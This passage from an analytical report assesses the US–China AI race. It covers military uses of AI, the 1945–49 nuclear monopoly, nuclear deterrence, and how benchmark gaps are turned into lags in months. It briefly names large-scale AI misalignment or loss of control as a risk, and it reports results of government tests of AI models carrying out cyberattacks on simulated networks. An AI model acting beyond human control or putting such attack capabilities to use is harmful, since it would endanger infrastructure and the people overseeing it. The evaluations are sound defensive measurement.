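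A lead in AI could also bring influence over the world's information, since developers shape the answers their models give. CNAS recommends that Washington limit the reach of authoritarian digital infrastructure and offer AGI that is compatible with democracy and leaves other countries free to make their own choices. A government that used this influence to bias a model's answers would risk losing it, since foreigners who noticed could switch to another model and their governments could ban the biased one. The danger is greater if the bias is too slight for them to notice.

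AGI could also bring new military capabilities, but armed forces would have to obtain the equipment, reorganize and train before they could use many of them.

The remaining two mechanisms can easily weaken the leader. One is large-scale misalignment or loss of control, which could harm the country that built the system before any other. The other is the political effect of AGI at home and abroad. If millions of people lost their jobs, their anger could divide the country or bring down its government. CNAS therefore recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society. A country that adopted AGI more slowly and kept its people's support might do better than the leader, at least for a while.

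CNAS describes its method as "informed speculation", so the five mechanisms are best treated as a list of things to investigate. They don't show how large each effect would be, or whether the gains from the first three would exceed the losses from the last two. The report also recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Preparing for theft makes sense only if the first country to build AGI would not already have won.

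CNAS also considers what each government would face when both are pursuing AGI, when one is close to it, when only one has it, and when both do. It warns that these phases may not be clearly separate, because AGI may not arrive at a definite, observable moment.

### The delay in military use

The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* calls the American lead in AI effectively meaningless in military terms. It puts the lead at three to seven months, while armed forces take years to absorb AI and gain a battlefield advantage from it. Aaron Estes, a former defense and intelligence official interviewed in the article, thinks that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems.

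This seems right for a fleet of autonomous aircraft, which somebody has to design, build and learn to fly. It is less convincing for hacking, where an intelligence agency might use a new model within days to find flaws in an enemy's software. So Anthropic's claim that a government could field new capabilities within weeks may be true of some uses of AI and badly wrong about others.

Armed forces can also have the same technology for years and get very different results. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) gives the example of the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy, the best in the world at using battleships, at first saw carriers as a way to provide spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields, which transformed naval warfare. The article describes AI as much more like electricity or the internal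 combustion engine than like a weapon. If so, a lead in models is weak evidence of which armed forces will find the best use for them.

### Four competitions in future warfare

In the January 2026 RAND paper *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette and colleagues divided warfare into four contests that recur in most wars: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralized against decentralized command, and cyber offense against cyber defense. For each, they asked what would change if human brainpower were no longer scarce. They call their results preliminary.

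#### Quantity and quality

RAND's authors expect quantity to gain ground, because AI makes uncrewed aircraft cheaper and more capable. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the reasoning with Lanchester's square law, a model of combat from the time of the First World War:

Fighting strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)²

If 300 excellent fighter aircraft face 950 cheap ones, and each excellent aircraft is nine times as effective as a cheap one, the excellent force has a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the cheap force has 950² = 902,500. The cheap force wins and, if both sides fight to the end, has about 300 aircraft left. The formula squares the number of aircraft because a larger force does more shooting and also divides the enemy's fire among more targets.

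Three times as many aircraft are therefore enough to cancel a ninefold advantage in quality. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly that advantage over the American P-51 Mustang in 1945. According to the RAND paper, this is probably about the largest gap in quality that anyone can achieve against a sophisticated opponent.

The new element is cost. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie would. At that ratio, 950 robots cost about as much as 202 J-20s. If both sides spent the same amount, each J-20 would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as effective as a robot to make up for the difference in numbers.

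The square law assumes that every aircraft can fire at any enemy and switches targets as soon as it destroys one. If the aircraft met in separate duels, each side's strength would be proportional to its numbers rather than to their square, and the 300 excellent fighters would win easily, by 2,700 to 950. Real air combat falls somewhere between, and cheap aircraft also need enough range to reach the battle. The RAND paper accepts that expensive systems will keep important roles. But if it is broadly right, factories may matter more than the quality of the AI, once the AI is good enough to fly the aircraft. That would favor China, which manufactures more than any other country.

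#### Hiding and finding

AI can combine data from many sensors quickly, which helps the side looking for targets. The RAND study predicts that better hiding will offset much of this advantage. It proposes "fog of war machines", AI systems that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. A force could then stay hidden even if its signals were detected, because the other side couldn't tell them from the fake ones.

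Suppose a country hides 10 missile launchers among 90 decoys, and its enemy has 40 missiles. If the enemy can't tell them apart, it will destroy four real launchers on average. If better AI lets the enemy rule out two thirds of the decoys, only 40 possible targets remain, and it can destroy all 10 launchers. The defender can restore the original odds by tripling the decoys to 270, because ruling out two thirds of those still leaves 100 possible targets. Who wins depends on whether decoys are cheaper than the sensors and missiles needed to counter them.

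ScienceBlog reports a mathematical argument that favors the hider. Combining data from several sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. This doesn't prove that finding will fail, because an approximate answer is often good enough to aim a missile. A stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyze information it doesn't have.

#### Command and cyber defense

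The same point underlies the finding on command. RAND expects mission command, in which senior commanders set objectives and local units decide how to achieve them, to remain better than putting a single machine in charge of everything or letting swarms of drones decide for themselves. Headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't, and AI could make both cleverer without giving either the other's information. By contrast, an article from NDU Press (2026), the publisher of the US National Defense University, calls superiority in data analysis the critical element of military superiority. The two views conflict less when communications are good, because analysts then have most of the front-line units' information.

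In cyber warfare, the attacker has an advantage because it needs only one flaw, while the defender has to protect everything. Researchers at RAND think AI could reduce this advantage in the long term, mainly by helping programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. Attackers would always be able to get into some networks, and the defender's AI tools would give them something new to attack. In the meantime, a country could lose a war if its rival's AI found the flaws in old software first.

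Together, the findings favor mass, deception, mission command and resilient networks. In a summary of the study published by Homeland Security News Wire, the authors warn the United States against using AI to reinforce its existing methods in the hope of gaining an unassailable first-mover advantage. They advise it to assume its adversaries will be sophisticated and will adapt.

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–1949

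The closest historical case of one country alone having a revolutionary technology is the United States with the atomic bomb between 1945 and 1949. It tested the first bomb in July 1945 and dropped two more on Japan in August. The Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949.

America's early lead in atomic weapons was smaller than it looked. The United States had 9 atomic bombs in mid-1946, 13 a year later and about 50 in mid-1948. At that time, a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one bomb, and only about thirty bombers could carry them. American leaders kept these numbers so secret that many of their own military planners didn't know them.

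James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, thought the American monopoly on the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union more manageable in Eastern Europe. Military planners wanted the bomb to deter an attack on Western Europe, where the Red Army was much stronger than the forces facing it. The United States also tried to turn its lead into permanent rules. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted it to give them up first.

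The United States got much less than it wanted. Japan surrendered, but historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, because the Soviet Union entered the war against it the same week. The monopoly may have discouraged an attack on Western Europe while the American armed forces shrank from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million, but nobody can show that Stalin would otherwise have attacked. Stalin kept control of Eastern Europe and rejected Baruch's plan. In February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia, and in June Soviet forces blockaded West Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, though these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Western allies eventually defeated the blockade by flying in food and coal.

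The monopoly achieved so little partly because the bombs could not have won a war quickly. In May 1949 a committee of officers under the American general Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. The committee did not expect this to make the Soviet Union surrender. The country had lost some 27 million people in the war against Germany and kept fighting. Its army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in response.

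To make its monopoly on the bomb permanent, the United States would have had to destroy the Soviet atomic program or convincingly threaten to. Bertrand Russell and some American officers favored a threat or an attack, but Truman's government never adopted preventive war as its policy and relied mostly on secrecy. In 1946 Congress passed a law that stopped the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the bomb and then built its own. The secrecy came too late, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies had already given Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. Washington also overestimated how long its monopoly would last. American intelligence thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953.

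### Where the analogy with AI fails

The American nuclear monopoly shows that a government can hold a large lead without a workable theory of victory. Washington expected its dominance to make Moscow accept its terms, but Stalin refused them and built his own bomb, guessing correctly that the Americans would not attack in the meantime. A country with a lead in AI would face similar problems. Its rival might steal the technology, refuse to bargain from weakness, and doubt that the leader would use its full strength.

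A country either has an atomic bomb or doesn't. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, argues that AI has no such threshold. It improves continuously, and no single advance gives a decisive advantage, let alone a permanent one. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that the United States would not become supreme just by reaching artificial superintelligence (ASI) a week before China. If China stayed almost as capable, it would probably keep its power. But a large enough gap could still leave China helpless, so a wide lead could be decisive even without a threshold.

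In some ways, AI is easier to convert into power than the atomic bomb was. The United States needed years to produce fifty bombs, but a developer can copy a finished model onto as many chips as it has. AI also earns money in peacetime and may help to build better AI, whereas an atomic bomb did nothing to speed up the design of the next one. A leader in AI might therefore gain more in four years than the United States did in its four years as the only nuclear power.

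Some differences between AI and the atomic bomb make a lead in AI harder to turn into power. After Hiroshima, governments knew what an atomic bomb could do. A government with a superior AI might have to demonstrate it before a rival gave in, and the demonstration could help the rival defend itself. If the government showed that its AI could shut down a power grid, for instance, the rival's engineers would look for the flaw and repair it. Much AI also belongs to companies that want to sell it abroad, whereas the makers of the bomb had no such aim.

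Above all, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons in 1945, so the United States could have attacked it without fear of nuclear retaliation, whereas China and Russia both have nuclear weapons today.

### Nuclear forces as a limit

For AI to give one nuclear power control over another, it would have to remove the weaker country's ability to strike back. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed this limit in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" They say that if AI does undermine deterrence, it could make a state unrivaled in its ability to threaten and dominate its adversaries.

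An attacker might try to find and destroy every hidden weapon, shoot down the surviving missiles, or stop the victim's leaders from giving the order to fire. Finding every weapon is extremely difficult because the attacker must make almost no mistakes. Suppose the victim has 50 hidden launchers, some on submarines and some on trucks, and the attacker's success against each is independent of the others.

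| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 50 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.98% | 99% |

Even if the attacker had a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, which would be a remarkable military achievement, there would still be a 39 percent chance that at least one survived. A single submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy several cities. The attacker also cannot practice against a real opponent, so its leaders would have to stake their country on an AI system's estimate of its own accuracy.

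Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that a large AI lead could make a disarming first strike possible. Such a strike might begin and end a war between great powers within hours and leave the victim at the attacker's mercy. The table's assumption of independence is the weakest part of the case against him. If AI made the oceans transparent, it would expose all the submarines at once. If it got into the network that carries the order to fire, all the launchers might fail together, however well their crews had hidden them. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* describes AI as a special risk to these command and communication systems.

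Nuclear states have prepared for the loss of communications. Each British prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters that tell submarine captains what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. An AI cannot hack these letters because they are on paper, in a safe on each submarine. An attacker could rely on disabling command alone only if it knew that the crews had no such instructions or would not follow them.

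Predictions that technology will end mutual assured destruction also predate the current excitement about AI. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2006 that the United States was close to being able to destroy Russia's and China's nuclear forces in a first strike, because American weapons had become more accurate while Russia's forces had decayed. They repeated the warning in 2023. No American government has acted on this supposed ability, even against the much smaller Chinese arsenal of 2006. Either the ability did not exist or no president trusted it enough to use it. A leader who seemed to gain a similar ability from AI would have the same reasons for doubt.

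Nuclear weapons protect a country only against threats for which its leaders might plausibly use them, so they do not prevent it from losing markets, allies or technological independence. In *America is still beating China in the AI race* (Noahpinion), the economics writer Noah Smith imagines China using a big lead in AI to hack American banks and erase people's savings. The United States would hardly launch nuclear missiles in reply, and it could not hack China back, because China's better AI would be defending Chinese systems. Smith probably underestimates the other options, since Washington could seize Chinese assets or blockade Chinese shipping. But he is right that a large lead could give a country a good deal of power that nuclear deterrence would not stop it from using.

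This limits what the leader can try to win. An article in War on the Rocks about a possible war over Taiwan says that any theory of victory against a nuclear power must include a way to keep the war limited. The same is true of coercion with AI. The leader could demand trade concessions, but if it demanded that the rival's government give up power, that government would have little left to lose by threatening nuclear war.

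A rival that feared losing its deterrent would also respond before the leader was ready. If the country in the table built another 150 hidden launchers, an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one would have only a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. But building them would take years. The rival could respond faster, and more dangerously, by planning to fire as soon as its sensors reported an attack. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war in which the country with the better AI would be a target.

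## How position in the contest is measured

People who ask who is ahead in AI usually look at one of four things: the capability of each side's best models, its resources (chips, electricity, researchers and money), the number of people and firms using its AI, or an index that combines these. The first three bear on different criteria of victory. Capability gaps show whether a country has the kind of lead Anthropic wants. Resources help predict whether it will keep that lead, and figures on chips also show whether a policy of denial is working. Adoption and market share matter if winning means having the most widely used AI. A composite index mixes these criteria, so it can't show whether any one of them has been met.

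There is no standard measure of human control over AI or of who has the final say over how it is used. Counting incidents like the attack on Hugging Face would be a first step toward measuring human control, but a country that hid its incidents would look the safest. No test of models can show that anyone has a decisive strategic advantage.

### Turning scores into months

The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, and its scale is arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. To say what a gap of a few points means, one needs to know how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI puts the rate at about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). So:

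Lag in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

A lag of four months is then about 4.7 points. The best score among models without this kind of reasoning rose by only 6 points a year, so gaining 4.7 points would take more than nine months at that rate. A follower can therefore reduce its lag in time without narrowing its gap in points, just as the second of Kokotajlo's two cars gets closer in time but not in distance.

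Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, scored 157.3, the highest of any Chinese model in Epoch's data up to mid-August. No leading American model has exactly that score, so there is no obvious date from which to measure Kimi K3's lag. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to choose one. Counting from the frontier model with the next higher score, GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, gives a lag of 4.4 months. Counting from the one with the next lower score, GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February, gives 5.3 months. The third way, which the writer prefers, is to draw a straight line through the frontier scores. Epoch's line passes 157.3 around 10 February, which gives 5.1 months.

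The score is also uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which on the same line corresponds to a lag of about seven months at the low end and three months at the high end.

For the lag between countries, Epoch AI uses a slightly different rule. It takes the best Chinese model on each day and measures how long ago the leading American model was last no better, counting scores within one point as equal. Kimi K3 scored 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, so by this rule it was 4.4 months behind at its release. If it had scored a quarter of a point higher, the two would have counted as equal, and the lag would have been 2.8 months, measured from the next American advance on 23 April.

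A lag counted this way also grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Kimi K3 was still China's best model in Epoch's data on 13 August, when the lag had reached 5.3 months. A lag measured on the day of a big Chinese release will nearly always be shorter than the average.

### Saturated tests and unreleased models

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so that it can no longer tell them apart. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, deals with this by borrowing a method from school examinations. CAISI (2026) assumes that each model i has an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and that the chance of success depends only on the difference:

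Chance of success = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

Here σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If the weaker of two models solves half the tasks on a hard test, its odds are 1 to 1, so a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves 91 percent. If the weaker model solves 95 percent of the tasks on an easy test, its odds are 19 to 1, so the stronger model has odds of 190 to 1 and solves 99.5 percent. The gap in scores falls from 41 percentage points to less than 5, even though the difference in ability is the same.

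CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows this pattern. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 42 and 80. GLM-5.2 scored higher on one of the mathematics tests, though within the margin of error, so a comparison based only on mathematics would suggest that China had caught up.

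Reports that give the gap as a percentage can mislead in the same way. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model on the LiveBench test scored 81.1 in September 2026, against 83.4 for Anthropic's, a gap of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. But the Chinese model also missed 18.9 points to Anthropic's 16.6, or about 14 percent more, which makes the gap look larger. Two months later Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited an index from the company Artificial Analysis on which the scores were 65 and 47.

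Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report, found that the American model led by 2.7 percent as of March 2026, based on ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Arena ratings are near 1,500 for the best models and have no natural zero, so a percentage gap means very little. This gap is about 40 points, which means people would choose the American model's answer about 56 times in 100. The gap may be small because people ask questions that both models answer well.

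Excluding unreleased models can instead make a real gap look smaller. CAISI's May chart includes only publicly released models, so it omits Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57. Without Mythos Preview, the American lead on this test falls from 36 percentage points to 20.

Even companies that release every model may wait different lengths of time before doing so. Suppose an American laboratory tests each finished model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory tests for one month. If the Chinese model comes out five months after an equally good American one, it was finished seven months after the American one. Outsiders seldom know how long either side waits.

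### Why estimates of China's lag differ

Recent estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from two months to eight, and both figures come from tests of the same model, DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were around two months old. CAISI found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before it saw any results, and some were private, so DeepSeek could not have trained on those. V4 Pro did worse on the private tests and on hacking tasks than on the tests DeepSeek reported. CAISI is part of the US government, which is one of the contestants, but its method was clearly the fairer one here.

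Epoch's data support CAISI's finding about V4 Pro. The model scored just below GPT-5, which puts it 8.5 months behind, counting from the release of the next frontier model above it. But Epoch gives a slightly higher score to another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, which came out four days earlier. By the same method, it was only five months behind. The two models' margins of error overlap, but much of the difference between a five-month and an eight-month lag in April came from which Chinese model the evaluators tested.

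The measured lag also depends on which skills are tested. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to an American model from December, and similar in hacking to one from February. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on 70 short tasks and just under seven months behind on multi-step attacks against simulated company networks. AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests. In most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

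| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own tests, April 2026 | V4 Pro with American models | About 2 months |
| Epoch, since January 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Leading open-weight models with best closed ones, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch's scores, July 2026 | Kimi K3 with the American frontier | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
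| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the American frontier | About 6 months |
| Epoch, 2023 to 2025 | Best Chinese models with best American ones | 7 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro with the American frontier | About 8 months |

The table mixes two kinds of lag. The national lag compares the best Chinese model with the best American one, whether or not anyone can download them. The open-weight lag compares the best downloadable model from any country with the best closed one. Epoch finds the two similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. If Chinese companies stopped giving away their best models, the open-weight lag might grow even though China had fallen no further behind.

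Converting a gap in points to a lag in months requires the frontier's rate of progress over the period in question. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models lag the frontier by an average of four months and 8 points. At the frontier's average rate of 14 points a year, 8 points would take nearly seven months. The frontier had recently been rising faster than that, which probably explains the difference. It went from 150.3 in October 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, a rate of about 21 points a year, and at that rate 8 points takes four and a half months.

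The most defensible estimate of the lag in general capability for the summer of 2026 is probably about five months, give or take a couple of months. Ahmed reported on 27 November that the lag might reach nine months because of chip controls and an American crackdown on distillation.

An average can also hide an ability that one side lacks entirely. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports test results rather than a lag in months. It found that the most capable American models ran code of their choice on the target, the most serious kind of attack, in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed all 32 in one of ten attempts.

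Accounting for price can reverse the ranking of two models. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro got less far in each attempt, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus 4.5.

Ranks are less informative than gaps measured in scores or months. Kimi K3 was third in the world on Artificial Analysis's ranking in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It fell because several American companies had released better models, not because it had become worse.

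### Computing power, money and users

The American advantage in resources is much larger than the advantage in models. Kahl estimates the advantage in computing power at about seven to one, and Parrack estimates it at about nine to one. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts private AI investment in 2025 at $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, although it warns that this leaves out Chinese government funds. If such large differences produce a lead of only about five months, either resources matter less than people suppose or China makes up for having fewer through copying and efficiency.

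National adoption is harder to compare because the available estimates conflict. China's official figure for the end of 2025 was 43 percent of the population using generative AI. Microsoft's AI Diffusion Report estimates that 28 percent of working-age Americans used it in the second half of that year, which put the United States 24th in the world. The report's estimate for China is lower still. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and has to adjust heavily for countries where few people use them. The Chinese figure comes from a state body, and China has an adoption target for 2027. A survey that asked the same question in both countries would allow a better comparison.

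There is no American equivalent of the industry ministry's figure of 10 billion downloads, which it claims for open-weight models, and the most comparable figures are older. "Economies of Open Intelligence" (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had 17.1 percent of Hugging Face downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, against 15.8 percent for American developers. OpenRouter, a service through which programmers reach many models, measures use more directly. Its December 2025 report found that Chinese open-weight models had handled about 13 percent of the text passing through the service over the previous year, and nearly 30 percent in some weeks. But OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to try cheap alternatives, since a bank that uses one American model under a long contract, for example, doesn't need the service.

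| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index, mid-August 2026 | 162.5 | 157.3 |
| Share of the world's AI computing power (Kahl) | About 70% | About 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2025 (Stanford) | $286 billion | $12 billion |
| Use of generative AI, late 2025 | 28% of working-age people (Microsoft) | 43% of population (official) |
| Downloads of new open models, year to August 2025 (Longpre and colleagues) | 15.8% | 17.1% |

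### Taking a composite index apart

A composite index combines several measures into one number, and its designers must decide how much weight to give each one. Suppose country A scores 90 for capability and 40 for adoption, and country B scores 70 for both. If w is the weight on capability, A's total is 90w + 40(1 − w), or 40 + 50w. B's total is 70 whatever the weights, so A leads only if w is more than 0.6. B leads by 70 to 65 with equal weights, but A leads by 75 to 70 if capability gets 70 percent of the weight.

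The result also depends on how the scores are combined. Some indices multiply scores instead of adding them, so that a country can't easily offset a weakness in one area with strength in another. If this index did, A would need about 69 percent of the weight on capability to win. Someone who thinks the contest is won by capability and someone who thinks it is won by adoption can therefore each build an index that supports their view, without any change in either country.

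Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is a good index to examine because users can change its weights. The version published in November 2024 ranked 36 countries on 42 indicators in areas including research, the economy, infrastructure and public opinion. The United States scored 70, China 40 and Britain 27.

The tool first rescales each indicator so that the top country gets 100 and the bottom country 0, which means a country's score can fall sharply even while the thing being measured grows quickly. By Stanford's figures, private investment in AI in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, which would give China a score of about 12. By 2025, Chinese investment had grown by nearly 60 percent, but American investment had more than quadrupled, so China's score would be about 4.

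The choice of indicators matters at least as much. In 2023, American organizations produced 61 notable AI models and Chinese organizations produced 15. In 2022, China accounted for 61 percent of AI patents granted worldwide and the United States for 21 percent. In an index of only investment, notable models and patents, weighted equally, the United States would score 78 and China 45. China would lead if patents had more than about 55 percent of the weight. Few people would give patents that much weight, since many are worth little, but adding publications and robots to the index would have nearly the same effect.

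Some of the tool's indicators have no clear connection with winning. For example, a country's score rises with the number of AI laws it has passed, regardless of what those laws do. The tool is useful as a collection of data, but its total score shouldn't be used as evidence that a country meets any of the criteria for victory.

### Gross and net resources

In "The Power of Nations" (2018), the political scientist Michael Beckley argues that most measures of national power make a more basic mistake. They count gross resources, meaning everything a country has, but a contest depends on net resources, meaning what remains after the country has met its costs. These costs are the inputs that production uses up, the food and services that keep the population alive, and the police and armed forces that keep order and protect the borders. A populous, poor country may therefore have an enormous economy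 but very little to spare. Nineteenth-century China, for example, had one of the largest economies in the world but lost wars to Britain and Japan.

Nobody has good accounts of these costs for every country, so Beckley multiplies total output by output per person as a rough substitute. He reports that this measure predicts the winners of past wars and disputes better than total output or the standard index of military and industrial resources does.

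In 2025 American output was about 1.6 times China's at market exchange rates, and output per person was about 6.5 times as high. Beckley's measure multiplies the two, which gives the United States roughly ten times China's net resources. Adjusted for lower prices in China, China's economy is the larger of the two, and the American advantage in net resources falls to a little over two to one. The distinction between total and net resources therefore matters a great deal, but this way of measuring it is crude.

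The same distinction applies to computing power. Suppose the leader has 70 units and uses 60 of them to serve customers, while the follower has 10 and uses 4. The leader has seven times as much computing power but only 10 units left for research, against the follower's 6. A company that gives away its models can use less of its computing power to serve customers, because many of its users run the models on their own chips. Serving customers also brings in money for more chips, unlike Beckley's costs, which are pure losses. In an emergency, a government might also order companies to switch some of the chips that serve customers to research.

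### Net assessment

Net assessment uses the word "net" in another sense, comparing rivals by judging how their strengths and weaknesses would interact in a particular contest. Andrew Marshall, its best-known practitioner, ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from 1973 to 2015. In a 1966 RAND paper, "Problems of Estimating Military Power", he complained that analysts compared armed forces by counting them. In May 1940, for instance, France and its allies had more tanks than Germany, but Germany defeated them in six weeks because it used its tanks more effectively.

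Marshall's office studied trends over many years and differences between the two sides that a count would miss. Its classic example is the American bomber force, which led the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defenses along its very long borders. Much of the bombers' value came from prompting that spending. Marshall also wanted his office to diagnose a situation and leave the choice of policy to others.

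A net assessment of AI would begin by choosing one contest. Suppose a crisis over Taiwan breaks out in 2027, and Chinese hackers use AI to try to cut off power and water in American cities. China would aim to cause enough disruption to delay an American response, while American utilities would try to keep running or to recover within days.

The United States is ahead if only models are compared. American companies can use the best models to find flaws in the utilities' software before Chinese models can find them. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders. But finding a flaw helps only if somebody installs the repair. If utilities repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems every three months, and Chinese hackers can find the same flaws five months later, about 31 percent of the systems will still be vulnerable by then.

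| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Still vulnerable after 5 months | Still vulnerable after 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 31% | 16% |
| 1 month | 3% | 0.4% |

Extending the American lead from five months to eight would halve the share of vulnerable systems. Getting utilities to make repairs three times as fast would cut it by nine tenths with no change in the lead.

Other differences favor the attacker. Kahl says China's malicious software is already in place, so China may not need to find many new flaws. It can choose when to attack, and it needs to succeed in only a few cities. Its hackers can supply skills that Kimi K3 lacks or use a better, unreleased model. However, the AISI tests had no active defenders, so the models would probably do worse against a well-run network. Washington could threaten to do the same to Chinese cities, which might deter an attack but wouldn't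 restore water service after one.

This sketch suggests that the United States could be well ahead in models but no better than even in this contest. A fuller assessment should determine, above all, how long utilities take to install fixes and whether they can run their equipment by hand. The standard rankings cover neither. An assessment of a different contest, such as selling AI services in Indonesia, would need different facts and might show the other side ahead.

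### When a measure becomes a target

Any of these measures becomes less useful once people have a reason to improve their score on it directly. The British economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

AI companies have long had a reason to raise their benchmark scores. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena that it had tuned for conversation, and it ranked second. The public version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. Officials reporting on AI Plus are also tempted to inflate their results. If governments began to measure the contest by downloads, companies could easily inflate the count by having computers download the same files repeatedly.

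CAISI keeps some tests secret and chooses them in advance, which is a partial remedy. But secret tests also become less useful over time, because each developer whose model takes one may see the questions. CAISI notes that outsiders may already have seen some of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles it uses.

The lag in months may be the most dangerous of these measures to use as a target. It depends on when companies release their models, so a government could lengthen its measured lead by pressing its companies to release sooner. If American companies cut their testing before release from three months to one, the measured lead would grow by two months. Their models would be no better, and the companies would have had less time to test them for safety.
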